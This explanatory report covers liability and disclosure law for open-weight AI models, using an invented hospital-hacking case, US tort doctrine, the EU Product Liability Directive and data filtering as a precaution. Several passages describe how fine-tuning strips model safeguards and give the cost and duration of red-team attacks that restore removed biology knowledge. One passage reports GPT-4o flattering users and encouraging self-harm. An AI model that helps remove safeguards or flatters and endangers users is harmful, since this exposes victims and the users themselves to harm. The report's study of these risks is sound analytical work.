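# Liability and Security-Disclosure Rules for Open-Weight AI Models, and Why They Are Hard to Legislate in Time

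## What are open weights, and what must the law decide about their release?

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download, run and change it. Well-known examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Liability law and disclosure law apply most directly to such a release. Liability law determines who pays when a model contributes to harm. Disclosure law determines what the developer and others must tell users, authorities or the public about a model's dangers and flaws, and when. Publishing weights makes both harder to apply, because the developer gives up most of its control over the model.

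### What a developer publishes

A model's parameters, usually called weights, are numbers. A language model converts text into numbers, runs them through a long chain of multiplications and additions in which the weights are the multipliers, and converts the result into a prediction of what text comes next. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the predictions are good. The model gpt-oss-120b is named for its roughly 120 billion weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains that weights capture what a model has learned. This includes useful skills, dangerous ones, and the trained habit of refusing certain requests. The weights are stored in files that can be copied like any others.

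Most people use AI without holding a model's weights. They type into a website or an app, and the model runs on the company's servers. The company can filter what goes into and comes out of the model, tie each request to an account, cut off an abusive customer, or shut the whole service down. Someone who downloads the weights runs the model on their own or rented computers, without any of these controls unless they install them. Developers can publish filters with the weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who holds the model can easily switch the filters off.

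The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by over 100 experts, sorts model releases by how much access they give. A company can offer a model only through its own application (Midjourney v7), through an interface that other programs can call (Claude 4), or through an interface that also lets customers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset (GPT-5). In all three cases, the weights stay on the company's machines. With Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1, users can download the weights. A few projects, such as BLOOM, also publish their code and training data.

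Most downloadable models are not open source, though people often call them that. Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that places few restrictions on using or changing it. Most open-weight developers keep their training code and data private, and some attach restrictive licences, as Meta does with Llama. The label matters when a statute exempts open-source models, because someone must then decide whether a model with public weights, secret training data and a restrictive licence qualifies.

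Security fixes also work differently for open-weight models than for open-source software. Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source web software Drupal, describes how the project handles flaws in *Responsibility follows control* (2026). Someone reports a flaw privately, and the security team prepares a fix before publishing an advisory that tells site owners to upgrade. Nobody can force owners to upgrade, but they have good reason to, because the flaw usually endangers them. A person who wants a model's help with a crime has no reason to install a version that refuses.

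### What changes once the weights are out

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back afterwards. Casper and colleagues compare two cases from OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a model it ran on its own servers. Outsiders found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier one. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights people were downloading more than three million times a month. Platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete the copies they store, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* this is a real barrier for casual users. It does not stop anyone who has saved the files or found them elsewhere.

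Anyone can also change the copies. Fine-tuning can add abilities or remove refusals, and at present a modest effort is enough to strip most safeguards. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards, and that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, observe that once a skilled team has stripped a model and reposted it, ordinary users can simply download the result. One of the two organisations behind the framework, Z.AI, is itself a Chinese developer of open-weight models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues add that fine-tuning on harmless data can also wear down safeguards. A court would therefore have to consider that a modifier may make a model more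 dangerous without intending to or noticing.

Finally, the developer cannot see what people do with the model. It has no user accounts or logs to check, and when somebody misuses a copy, it usually cannot trace the act to a person. There are partial substitutes, such as hidden marks in the weights that help an investigator work out which model a variant came from, but Tse and colleagues say these are harder to sustain in published weights than in a hosted service. This lack of visibility deprives victims of evidence and limits what the developer can know about ongoing harm, which matters because many legal duties depend on what a party knew or should have known.

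Closed models also carry risks. Users can override a model's refusals through hosted fine-tuning services, and thieves can steal weights. The difference from open weights is that a company running a hosted model can usually intervene after the harm starts.

Open weights also have benefits that a badly written rule would take away. Researchers can examine a model directly instead of only sending it questions. A hospital can run one without passing patient records to another company, and security teams can adapt one to their own systems. Speakers of languages that no large company serves can train a model for themselves. An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) makes the economic case that open weights widen access, encourage competition and give American users more control over the technology they rely on.

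### From developer to user

Several parties may be involved between the training of an open-weight model and the harm it causes. The developer trains the model and decides whether to release the weights. A modifier changes a released model, usually by fine-tuning, and may pass it on. A host distributes the weights or runs the model for other people. A deployer builds the model into a product or service, and a user uses either that product or the model directly. One firm can fill several of these roles, and with a closed model it often fills nearly all of them.

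In Buytaert's account, the developer controls training, testing, documentation and the release itself. The host controls what it displays about a model's origin and what checks it runs on uploaded files. The deployer decides what data and tools the model can reach, which actions need a person's approval, and what the system logs. Buytaert argues that each party should be responsible for what it controls, and compares this to road safety, where manufacturers certify that their cars meet safety standards, drivers must pass a test, and in many states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone.

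The principle is probably the right starting point, but it has two gaps. First, the party with the most control over an attack is the attacker, who may have no money to pay damages. Second, the developer has nearly total control before release and almost none afterwards, so the developer's liability depends heavily on which moment a court considers. Casper and colleagues add that open-weight models often pass between many parties in several countries, which makes it harder to say who is accountable. Both Tse and colleagues and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treat responsibility for a harmfully modified model as unsettled.

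### An invented case

The following case is invented. Developer A trains a capable model, teaches it to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks, and publishes the weights. Modifier B downloads them, removes the safeguards and reposts the model. Host C, a platform that stores models for the public, distributes B's version. Attacker D downloads it and uses it to break into the computers of a hospital network, causing $200 million of damage.

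The hospitals never dealt with A, B or C. D is the obvious wrongdoer, but may be out of reach or unable to pay even a hundredth of the damages. B acted deliberately, but may be known only by a pseudonym. A and C can be identified and found, and may have insurance, but neither wanted the attack. There is no deployer, because D ran the model directly. A court would want to know three things that are still open: what tests A ran before release, whether anyone had warned C about B's version, and whether D could have done the same damage with another model.

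### The legal terms

In the United States, the hospitals would mostly rely on tort law, the body of rules on remedies for wrongful harm. It is largely state law, and judges developed much of it case by case. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) gives it three purposes: to compensate, deter and punish. In the invented case, making A pay would compensate the hospitals, but whether it would deter anything depends on what A could have done differently before release.

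Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The injured party must ordinarily prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury the law recognises. To prove causation, they must show that the harm would not have happened without the breach and that the link between the two is direct enough, which usually means that the defendant could reasonably have anticipated the harm. Courts have been less willing to hear negligence claims for purely economic losses, such as lost revenue.

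Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. The Congressional Research Service treats product liability, which makes a maker or seller answer for harm from a defective product, as a prominent example. One common justification is that a business can bear or insure against the loss more easily than the person it injures. The claimant has to show that a commercial seller sold the product, that the defect existed at the time of sale, and that the defect caused the injury. Nearly every one of these points is open to dispute when the product is a free download that a stranger has altered.

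A safe harbour is a rule that protects a party from some or all liability if that party meets stated conditions. A legislature might, for instance, shield developers who test a model in a set way and publish the results. The value of such a rule depends largely on whether the conditions require real precautions or just paperwork.

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. Congress can preempt state law expressly in a statute, or courts can infer preemption, for example where nobody could obey both the state and the federal rule. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), supporters of broad preemption want one national standard, while opponents value state experiments and state courts' role in compensating injured people. Because tort law is mostly state law, a federal AI statute could remove the hospitals' claim without replacing it, or leave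 it untouched, depending on the statute's wording.

### Telling people before release and after it

Disclosure before release happens while the developer can still decide not to release the model. It covers what the model can do, how the developer tested it, and how well the safeguards work. For open weights, a useful test also covers modified versions of the model, since people may end up using one of those. The developer fine-tunes its own model for harmful work and measures what a determined modifier could get it to do. Developers usually disclose this information in a model card, a document that accompanies the weights and describes the model's abilities, limits and test results.

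Reporting after release covers what people learn once the model is in use. Incident reporting means telling an authority that a model has caused, or nearly caused, serious harm. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it before making it public, as Drupal's contributors do. With a hosted model, the company that receives the report can repair the model for everyone. With open weights, the developer may be the last to hear of a problem, because the evidence lies with hosts, deployers, researchers and victims. The developer can publish a corrected version, but this does not fix or remove B's version. Reports can still warn possible targets, prompt C to take the files down, and inform the next release, but they cannot replace a test that the developer skipped.

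### Acting too early or too late

The timing of a rule matters more for open weights than for most products, and legislatures are slow. The pacing problem is the gap between a technology and the law that governs it when the technology changes faster. Marchant (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, argued that the law was, if anything, slowing down, with legislation in gridlock, regulation hard to change and courts very slow. Some problems then fall under obsolete rules, and others get no real oversight. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes the resulting dilemma as a choice between reckless action, meaning regulation without enough facts, and paralysis.

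Faster lawmaking would address the pacing problem but not the Collingridge dilemma, which is about knowledge rather than speed. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the dilemma in 1980. Early in a technology's life, society can still steer it but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", as Collingridge wrote in a passage quoted in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018).

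Open weights make the second half of the dilemma worse. Control over an ordinary technology fades gradually as people come to depend on it, but control over a particular set of weights ends on the day of release. The first half may be milder than usual, though, because closed models give advance notice of what open-weight models will be able to do. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, made this point in the *Recommendations* of a 2024 report on open weights. It proposed that the government track the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and an open-weight model gaining the same one. Restrictions work best within that window. Recent estimates put it at less than a year, which leaves little time to gather evidence, draft a rule and pass it.

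Collingridge advised keeping options open and preferring decisions that people can correct later. This advice does not settle whether weights should be released openly. Publishing them is extremely hard to correct, but Collingridge also warned against relying on any one technology, and people would have fewer options if everyone rented AI from three or four companies.

A more basic doubt is whether fast-changing technology needs new laws made quickly. *Law Proofing the Future* observes that legislators feel pressure to "do something" about each new abuse and can end up banning what general law already forbids. This is a good objection to new law for D, since breaking into a hospital's computers is unlawful whatever tool the intruder used. It is much weaker for A, B and C, because it is not obvious that general law covers them at all.

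## Who is liable under existing law when released weights cause harm?

In the invented case, A published the weights, B stripped out the safeguards, C hosted B's version, and D used it to do $200 million of damage. The hospitals could sue A, B and C in an American court under existing law, but they would have trouble winning. The claim against A, the party most likely to have money, would probably fail, either because D's crime came between the release and the harm or because D could have used another model. Unusually good evidence of what A knew before release might change that. New European rules that start to apply this month are easier on claimants, but they compensate only natural persons, so they could help an injured patient but not a hospital.

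### Negligence, step by step

The hospitals must first show that A owed them a duty of care. American courts generally expect care from anyone whose own conduct creates a foreseeable risk of physical harm, but they are much more reluctant to make one party protect strangers from someone else's crime. Publishing weights fits either description, and a judge who chooses the second could dismiss the case early.

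In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida applied Florida's version of the first rule to a chatbot company. Under that version, whoever creates a general and foreseeable risk owes a duty, provided they are "in a position to control the risk". A would argue that it lost that position when it published the weights. The hospitals would answer that their complaint is about the publication itself, which A controlled completely. The hospitals' answer seems right as far as it goes. But Character Technologies kept running its chatbot after launch, so the court did not have to consider a defendant that had given up control of its product.

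The best precedent for a developer sued over harm from its released weights is *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), in which New York's highest court held that handgun makers did not owe people shot with illegally obtained guns a duty of care in marketing those guns. The court reasoned partly that too many people stood between the maker and the shooter. Fewer people stand between the developer and whoever misuses the weights, but the developer knows even less about who they are.

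The next element is breach, and the best-known test for it is the Hand formula, which Judge Learned Hand set out in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. A party is careless if it skips a precaution whose burden is smaller than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Strictly, the relevant probability is the amount by which the precaution would have lowered the risk.

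Suppose A could have spent $3 million on removing hacking material from the training data and testing what a determined modifier could get out of the model, and everyone agrees on the $200 million loss. The answer then depends entirely on how much these precautions would have reduced the chance of that loss.

| Fall in the chance of such an attack | Expected loss avoided | Was A careless to skip it? |
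|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percentage points | $1 million | No |
| 1.5 percentage points | $3 million | Break-even |
| 5 percentage points | $10 million | Yes |

The hospitals' expert might testify that the release had a 10% chance of leading to an attack like D's, and that the precaution would have halved that chance. A's expert might agree that the precaution would have halved the chance but put it at only 1%. A was careless by a wide margin if the first estimate is right, but not if the second is. Neither expert has a long record of similar releases to draw on, and a jury that already knows about the attack will be tempted to accept the higher estimate.

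The formula's result also depends on which precaution is considered. If the hospitals argue that A should not have released the weights at all, the burden includes everything that users would have lost. If that loss is $40 million, the release must raise the chance of the attack by more than 20 percentage points to count as careless. But a court should also count every foreseeable harm that the precaution would reduce, not just this attack. Juries seldom do this calculation explicitly. They hear what a reasonable developer would have done, and evidence of what other developers do matters but is not conclusive. Hand held in 1932 that a whole industry of tugboat owners could be careless for not carrying radios.

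Factual cause may be the hardest step, because the hospitals must show that A's breach caused the damage, not just the release. If the breach was a missing test, they need evidence that the test would have found a problem and that A would then have withheld or changed the model. If the breach was weak refusal training, A can point out that B would have removed stronger training too. And if D could have downloaded an equally capable model from another developer, the hospitals' computers would have gone down anyway.

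Courts relax the but-for test when two wrongful acts were each enough to cause the harm, as when two fires merge and burn down a house. That exception fits poorly here, because another developer's model contributed nothing to the harm if it was never used. The developer whose model was used therefore has a stronger defense as open-weight models become more alike. The developer most exposed to liability is the one that releases a capability nobody else has made public, which is probably where the law should put the most pressure.

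D's crime raises a separate problem, because a deliberate crime by a third party often breaks the legal link between earlier carelessness and the harm. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, recognises an exception where the defendant's conduct was careless because it created the risk of that very crime. A locksmith who leaves a customer's door open, for example, can be liable for a burglary that follows. The hospitals would argue that the whole reason for testing a model's hacking ability is that hackers might misuse it, and they would seek A's own documents as evidence. If A's model card warned that modified versions could assist intrusions, A would find it hard to call the intrusion unforeseeable. A developer that never tested for this risk would have fewer damaging documents, although a jury could treat the failure to test as the breach.

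Finally, the hospitals must prove damages that the law will compensate. Injured patients have the strongest claims. The hospitals' own lost revenue, which may be much of the $200 million, is purely economic loss and harder to recover. A court could also reduce the award of a hospital that was partly at fault because it had ignored security updates. States differ on whether one defendant must pay the others' shares. If a jury assigned 70% of the fault to D, 20% to B and 10% to A, then in a state that limits each defendant to its own share, the hospitals could collect only $20 million from A. They would have to seek the rest from D, who is a criminal, and B, who is pseudonymous.

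### The modifier and the host

The legal case against B is easier to make than the case against A. B removed the safeguards on purpose and offered the result to the public, so there is little doubt that the harm was foreseeable, but B is hard to find.

C has more defences. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act bars many claims that treat a website as the publisher of material someone else supplied. C would certainly invoke it, though whether a file of weights counts as such material is debatable. The hospitals might instead claim that C aided D. In *Garcia*, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida said that aiding requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. The court let that claim proceed against Google, which had allegedly tailored its cloud services to Character Technologies. It contrasted this with the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling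 for Twitter, whose services the terrorist group ISIS had used on the same terms as everyone else. C is much closer to Twitter because it serves files to anyone. A warning about B's version would give C some knowledge, but providing an ordinary download still wouldn't be special help.

### Are weights a product?

Under strict product liability, the hospitals would not have to prove that A was careless. They might still have to argue most of the same points about burden and probability, because many states judge a product's design by whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk. They would also have to show that weights count as a product.

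When American courts decide what counts as a product, they start with physical things. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida noted that the older Restatement lists cars, water heaters and chairs as examples, while the newer one adds other items if people distribute and use them in a sufficiently similar way. Ideas and words are generally not products. The standard example is a case about a mushroom guide, described in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026). In 1988, two foragers relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, ate what they picked and needed liver transplants. They sued the publisher and lost. In 1991, the federal appeals court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them more like a compass than a book.

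The *Garcia* ruling applies this distinction to chatbots. Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, began using the Character.AI app in April 2023, became attached to a character based on *Game of Thrones*, and killed himself in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with it. His mother sued the company, its founders and Google. The defendants argued that the app was a service and that its output was protected speech. In May 2025, the court ruled that the app is a product for the purposes of her claims about its design, which included missing age checks, the lack of a way to report problems, and characters programmed to stutter and insist that they are human. Claims about the ideas or expressions in the conversations fall outside product liability. The judge also declined to hold, at that stage, that the output is speech.

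Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a legal survey, reads *Garcia* as a sign that courts are extending to AI the design-focused reasoning they developed for social media. That reasoning is contested. In 2023, a California state court found that Facebook was more like a service than a product, but later that year a federal court in the same state found that particular features of social media platforms could be products. *Garcia* was also a ruling on a motion to dismiss, so the judge had to take the mother's allegations as true. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that early wins of this kind may offer plaintiffs "false hope".

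All these rulings concern companies that operate a live service, and the design faults in *Garcia* were in an app. Someone who downloads bare weights gets no age check because there is no app to put one in. The hospitals could still argue that weights resemble the chart more than the mushroom book, since nobody reads them and a computer executes them, and that seems the better view. D's use raises the other half of the problem, because the model gave D information.

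One short passage in *Garcia* comes closer to open release. The mother also claimed that Google had supplied a component of the app. The court held that Google had supplied no component if she meant only that Character Technologies had used similar technology that Google had made public. It cited an earlier decision that a drug company does not become a supplier to generic manufacturers just because they copy its label. Her claim survived because she alleged that Google was much more deeply involved. A developer will quote this passage, but its reach is limited because published weights are the actual file that goes into the finished product, while "similar technology" may be only a shared idea.

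The older Restatement applies to one who sells a product, but courts have extended it to commercial leases and promotional samples, and Character.AI was free for most users. A company that publishes weights to win customers or developers would therefore struggle to escape liability on the ground that the download was free. A university lab might escape it, since it is not in the business of distributing products. The hospitals' claims would not be barred just because they were not party to the transaction, since Florida, among other states, lets foreseeable bystanders sue.

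B's alteration is the bigger obstacle. Strict liability traditionally requires the product to reach the user without substantial change, and B removed the safeguards. The hospitals would have to argue that the original design was defective because it let anyone remove them cheaply. Courts are divided on how far a maker is liable for alterations it could foresee.

### What a licence can disclaim

Most open licences state that the developer provides the material "as is", gives no warranty and accepts no liability. If a firm downloads the model, builds a billing tool on the weights and loses money because of the tool, the disclaimer may well defeat its claim against the developer.

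The hospitals, by contrast, never downloaded the model or accepted any terms, and a contract between A and B cannot waive a third party's right to sue in tort. A clause forbidding criminal use also does little for either the hospitals or A. It shows that A considered misuse, which helps A look careful but also helps prove that the misuse was foreseeable.

Disclaimers have nonetheless had a wider effect than their legal force would suggest. Choi (2025), in *Tainted Source Code*, lists "sticky license terms" among the reasons open-source software has long escaped tort liability, along with strong ideological commitments and the difficulty of suing unpaid and often anonymous contributors. Much of this protection is habit that nobody has tested very hard, and a well-funded AI company is a more attractive defendant than a volunteer.

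### Choi's case against an exemption for openness

*Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (2026), by law professor Bryan Choi, makes the most direct argument against carrying this habit over to AI. Choi observes that people tend to assume the "open source" label brings automatic immunity, so critics of open models focus on denying that the models deserve the label. Choi thinks this dispute is misplaced because liability should not depend on openness, and argues that making it do so revives charitable immunity.

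Under the doctrine of charitable immunity, American courts of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries refused to let injured people sue charities, usually reasoning that damages would drain money donors had given for good works. Charitable hospitals were among the main beneficiaries. Courts began to abandon the doctrine in the 1940s, reasoning that a patient injured by a charity is as badly hurt as any other and that charities can buy insurance. Most states have since abolished it or cut it back. Choi argues that giving something away for the public good is praiseworthy but does not remove the ordinary reasons for demanding care.

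Choi's *Tainted Source Code* offers a closer comparison, to donated food and blood. When someone fell ill from a donation, common law judges gave no weight to the fact that it was charitable. Legislatures later added limited protection. Since 1996, for example, a federal statute has shielded people who donate apparently wholesome food in good faith, but not those who are grossly negligent.

The comparison is imperfect, since bad food harms the person who eats it, while A's model harmed the hospitals through two other people's deliberate acts. But this difference does not support an exemption, because ordinary causation rules already account for those acts and would do so equally if A had sold the model.

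A stronger reply to Choi is economic. A company selling access to a closed model collects some of the benefit it creates and can raise prices to cover legal claims. A developer that gives weights away collects little of what researchers, small firms and patients gain from them. If it must pay for all the harm, it will release less than would be good for society, even when it is careful. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* warns that several American proposals, including state bills on developers' liability, would discourage open development of the most capable models.

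This reply is strong against strict liability, under which even a careful developer pays for harm. It is much weaker against negligence, the rule Choi defends, because a developer that takes reasonable care owes no damages, and the public benefits of release already count in its favour on the burden side of the Hand formula. It is weaker still for a company that releases weights to sell something else, because that company collects part of the benefit.

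The remaining worry is that a careful developer could still lose in court, because experts can disagree tenfold about the probability of harm, and that a lawsuit could ruin a small developer even if it wins. This is a decent argument for a conditional safe harbour for developers who could not bear the cost, but not for exempting every model labelled open. *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (Atkinson, 2025) proposes a safe harbour limited to genuine non-commercial research that meets strict criteria, and would hold all other open models to the same standards as closed ones. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) replaces the "open" label with "open spectrum AI", because systems are open to different degrees. An exemption for openness would need a cut-off on that spectrum, and developers would have good reason to do just enough to qualify.

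### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The EU has settled by statute some of the questions still being argued in American courts. The revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products whether or not they were careless. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Models released earlier, such as Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1, probably stay under the 1985 directive, and lawyers long disputed whether that directive covered software as a product.

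The directive's new definition of a product includes software. The recitals, which explain the articles, list AI systems as an example, whether the user runs them on a device or through the cloud. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* describes Europe's software liability rules as not applying to AI systems. That cannot be right for this directive, and the confusion may come from the separate AI Liability Directive, a proposal that the European Commission withdrew. Bare weights are less certain to be covered, because the recitals exclude information, the content of digital files and "mere source code". A developer could argue that a file of numbers is closer to those than to an AI system. That argument looks weak, because the file exists to be executed and the directive treats intangible items built into a product as components.

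If D's attack hit a hospital in Germany, the hospital could claim nothing under the directive, which compensates only natural persons. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, and the loss of non-professional data. A patient harmed because the attack delayed an operation could sue. Under Article 13, if a defect and D's crime together caused the damage, the crime would not by itself reduce what a liable manufacturer owed. This differs greatly from American law.

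The patient would still have to show that the model was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, including some misuse, and a warning is not enough to make an otherwise unsafe product safe. But the model did what D asked, and a product such as a kitchen knife is not defective merely because someone can use it to hurt people. The patient might argue that the public is entitled to expect safeguards that strangers cannot easily remove. It is unclear whether a court would agree. The directive works much better for accidents. If a deployer builds a medical assistant on A's weights and the assistant recommends a fatal dose, the deployer is liable as the manufacturer, and A may be liable as the manufacturer of a defective component.

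Claimants also get help with proof. Once a claimant shows that a claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court presumes a defect if the defendant does not comply, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it plainly malfunctioned in ordinary use. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect, or its link to the damage, if the claimant shows that it is likely. The recitals mention machine learning here and add that claimants need not explain how the AI system works. Defendants can rebut all these presumptions.

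This help is uneven with open weights. A can hand over training records and test results but has no logs of what D did. But the patient's expert can download the same model and examine it, which nobody can do with a closed model without the company's cooperation.

### Who controls a published model?

Much in the directive depends on whether the manufacturer still controls the product. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it put the product on the market. It loses that defence if the defect comes from a missing safety update or a substantial modification within its control.

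The definition of control is hard to apply to open weights. A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates. A can always publish a corrected version, so on a literal reading it keeps control for years, even though it cannot make anyone install the correction. A manufacturer also has control if it authorises a third party's modification. An open licence authorises everyone's modifications, so on that reading A would be liable for B's work. A court might well refuse to go that far, because blanket permission to unknown people is an odd kind of control.

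B becomes a manufacturer in its own right if it substantially modified the product outside A's control and supplied the result in the course of a commercial activity. A hobbyist would fall outside this rule. Unless other product safety rules set the threshold, a change in what the product does counts as substantial only if the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee it. The drafters had refurbished goods in mind. When the product is an AI model, a developer that conscientiously predicts the removal of its safeguards could make it harder to shift liability to the person who removes them.

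When the manufacturer is outside the EU, it remains liable, but the injured person can also turn to its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. If there is neither, a fulfilment service provider (a firm that stores, packs or ships the goods) may have to pay. These rules suit physical goods but are harder to apply when a German user downloads weights directly from an American or Chinese developer. There may be no importer, and a website that stores files does not obviously provide warehousing or dispatch. As a last resort, a distributor is liable if it cannot name a responsible party in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of the injured person's request. This rule could apply to C, but only if C counts as a distributor and not as a mere intermediary. The surest defendant is a European deployer that built the foreign model into its own product.

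### Free weights and paid hosting

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside the course of a commercial activity. Suppose a developer gives its weights away under a permissive licence and earns its money by hosting the same model for paying customers. The exclusion applies only if the weights count as free and open-source software and the developer developed or supplied them outside the course of a commercial activity.

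First, the weights must be free and open-source software. The recitals describe this as software whose source code is openly shared and which users may freely access, use, modify and redistribute. A page by Interoperable Europe lists the definitions in several EU laws, and they differ widely. One covers AI models and refers to public weights and information on architecture and use, while the Product Liability Directive refers only to source code. A court could apply the definition written for AI models, or hold that a model with secret training code does not qualify. A licence that restricts who may use the model would weaken A's position.

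Second, A must be acting outside a commercial activity, and it probably isn't. The directive treats free supply as commercial if it happens in the course of business, and the recitals give sponsoring campaigns as an example. A's best counterargument is that the recitals on open-source software mention only supply in exchange for a price or personal data, and nobody pays for the download.

The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, has a similar exclusion. According to OpenForum Europe (2023), legislators agreed that supplying open-source software is not commercial if its manufacturer does not monetise it. According to Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source*, Commission guidance on the Act treats selling paid editions as commercial, along with monetising services through the software, which A does. The guidance does not bind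 courts that apply the Product Liability Directive, but it supports the same conclusion as the directive's own text.

A university that publishes weights and sells nothing would have a good claim to the exclusion, and so in principle would a non-profit foundation. If a company then builds the university's model into a product, only the company is liable for the model's defects. The exclusion therefore depends on the commercial activity around a release and has little to do with how dangerous the model is.

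### Where the directive is already national law

A directive binds member states, and each must write it into national law. The deadline for this one is 9 December 2026, and many states will miss it. By late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany has since finished too. Its parliament passed the law on 8 October, and the official gazette published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Austria still had only a ministry draft on 4 December.

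The national laws will also differ somewhat. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, a survey by Covington lawyers (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026), found that most of the drafts let manufacturers escape liability if the science of the day could not have revealed the defect, but Finland's does not. Developers often discover a model's abilities after release, so that difference could decide a case. Denmark's draft makes distributors liable unless they prove they were not at fault, which could matter to a host like C.

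In a state that misses the deadline, an injured person cannot rely directly on the directive against a private company. The courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the person may be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay. Patients in Madrid and Munich could therefore have quite different claims over the same model at the same time.

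## What can a developer do to make a release safer?

Whether a developer took reasonable care depends on which precautions it could have taken. Developers of open-weight models have few available, and nearly all of them must be in place before release. Removing dangerous material from the training data works well for some kinds of knowledge and poorly for others. Developers routinely train models to refuse harmful requests, but this training is easy to undo. The best way to find out whether releasing a model is a mistake is to test what a malicious user could get out of it by modifying it, although testing does not itself make the model safer.

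### Removing dangerous material from the training data

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model and only discourages its use. Filtering removes dangerous material from the data before training. If the data never covered a subject, anyone who modifies the model must teach it that subject from scratch.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested data filtering on biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data, using 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) for each. Their filter first passed every document that contained fewer than two terms from a blocklist, which was more than 90% of the documents. A small classifier then screened the rest. The whole process used less than 1% of the computing power that training took. A stricter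 version skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist caught, which was 8% to 9% of the total.

The researchers measured the effect with multiple-choice questions about harmless facts closely related to the dangerous ones. They had to clean up the questions first, because always picking the longest answer scored 46%, while random guessing should score 25%. On a harder version of the test, which did not show the model the options side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

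The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on scientific text about the missing subject. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights) and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on harmless text did not weaken the filtered models, but it quickly undid the main rival method.

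In absolute terms this is a modest barrier. The attack took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that running it longer would cost little. They think the main obstacle is finding good training material. Building their dataset and its tests cost over $200,000, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. The expense and difficulty would probably stop an amateur but not a government.

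Even a filtered model can use dangerous information that someone supplies, for instance through a search tool. A second safeguard, which disrupts how the model processes harmful text, helped prevent this, but no combination the researchers tried withstood attacks that used both fine-tuning and supplied information. They point out that a person with a search tool could read the same results without the model. That argument gets weaker as models get better at turning many papers into a plan.

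OpenAI got much less out of its own filtering. Before releasing gpt-oss, it cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without this cut, and found no substantial difference in biology. This is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, where the researchers tried to remove nearly everything on the subject, while OpenAI left about half of the material in those datasets. A court therefore learns very little from a developer's statement that it "filtered" its data unless the developer also reports how much it removed and what the model could do afterwards.

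### The case of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hacking knowledge is harder to filter out than biology knowledge, because breaking software takes many of the same skills as writing and repairing it. Casper and colleagues list this as an open problem. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published a rare comparison of the same model with and without such filtering.

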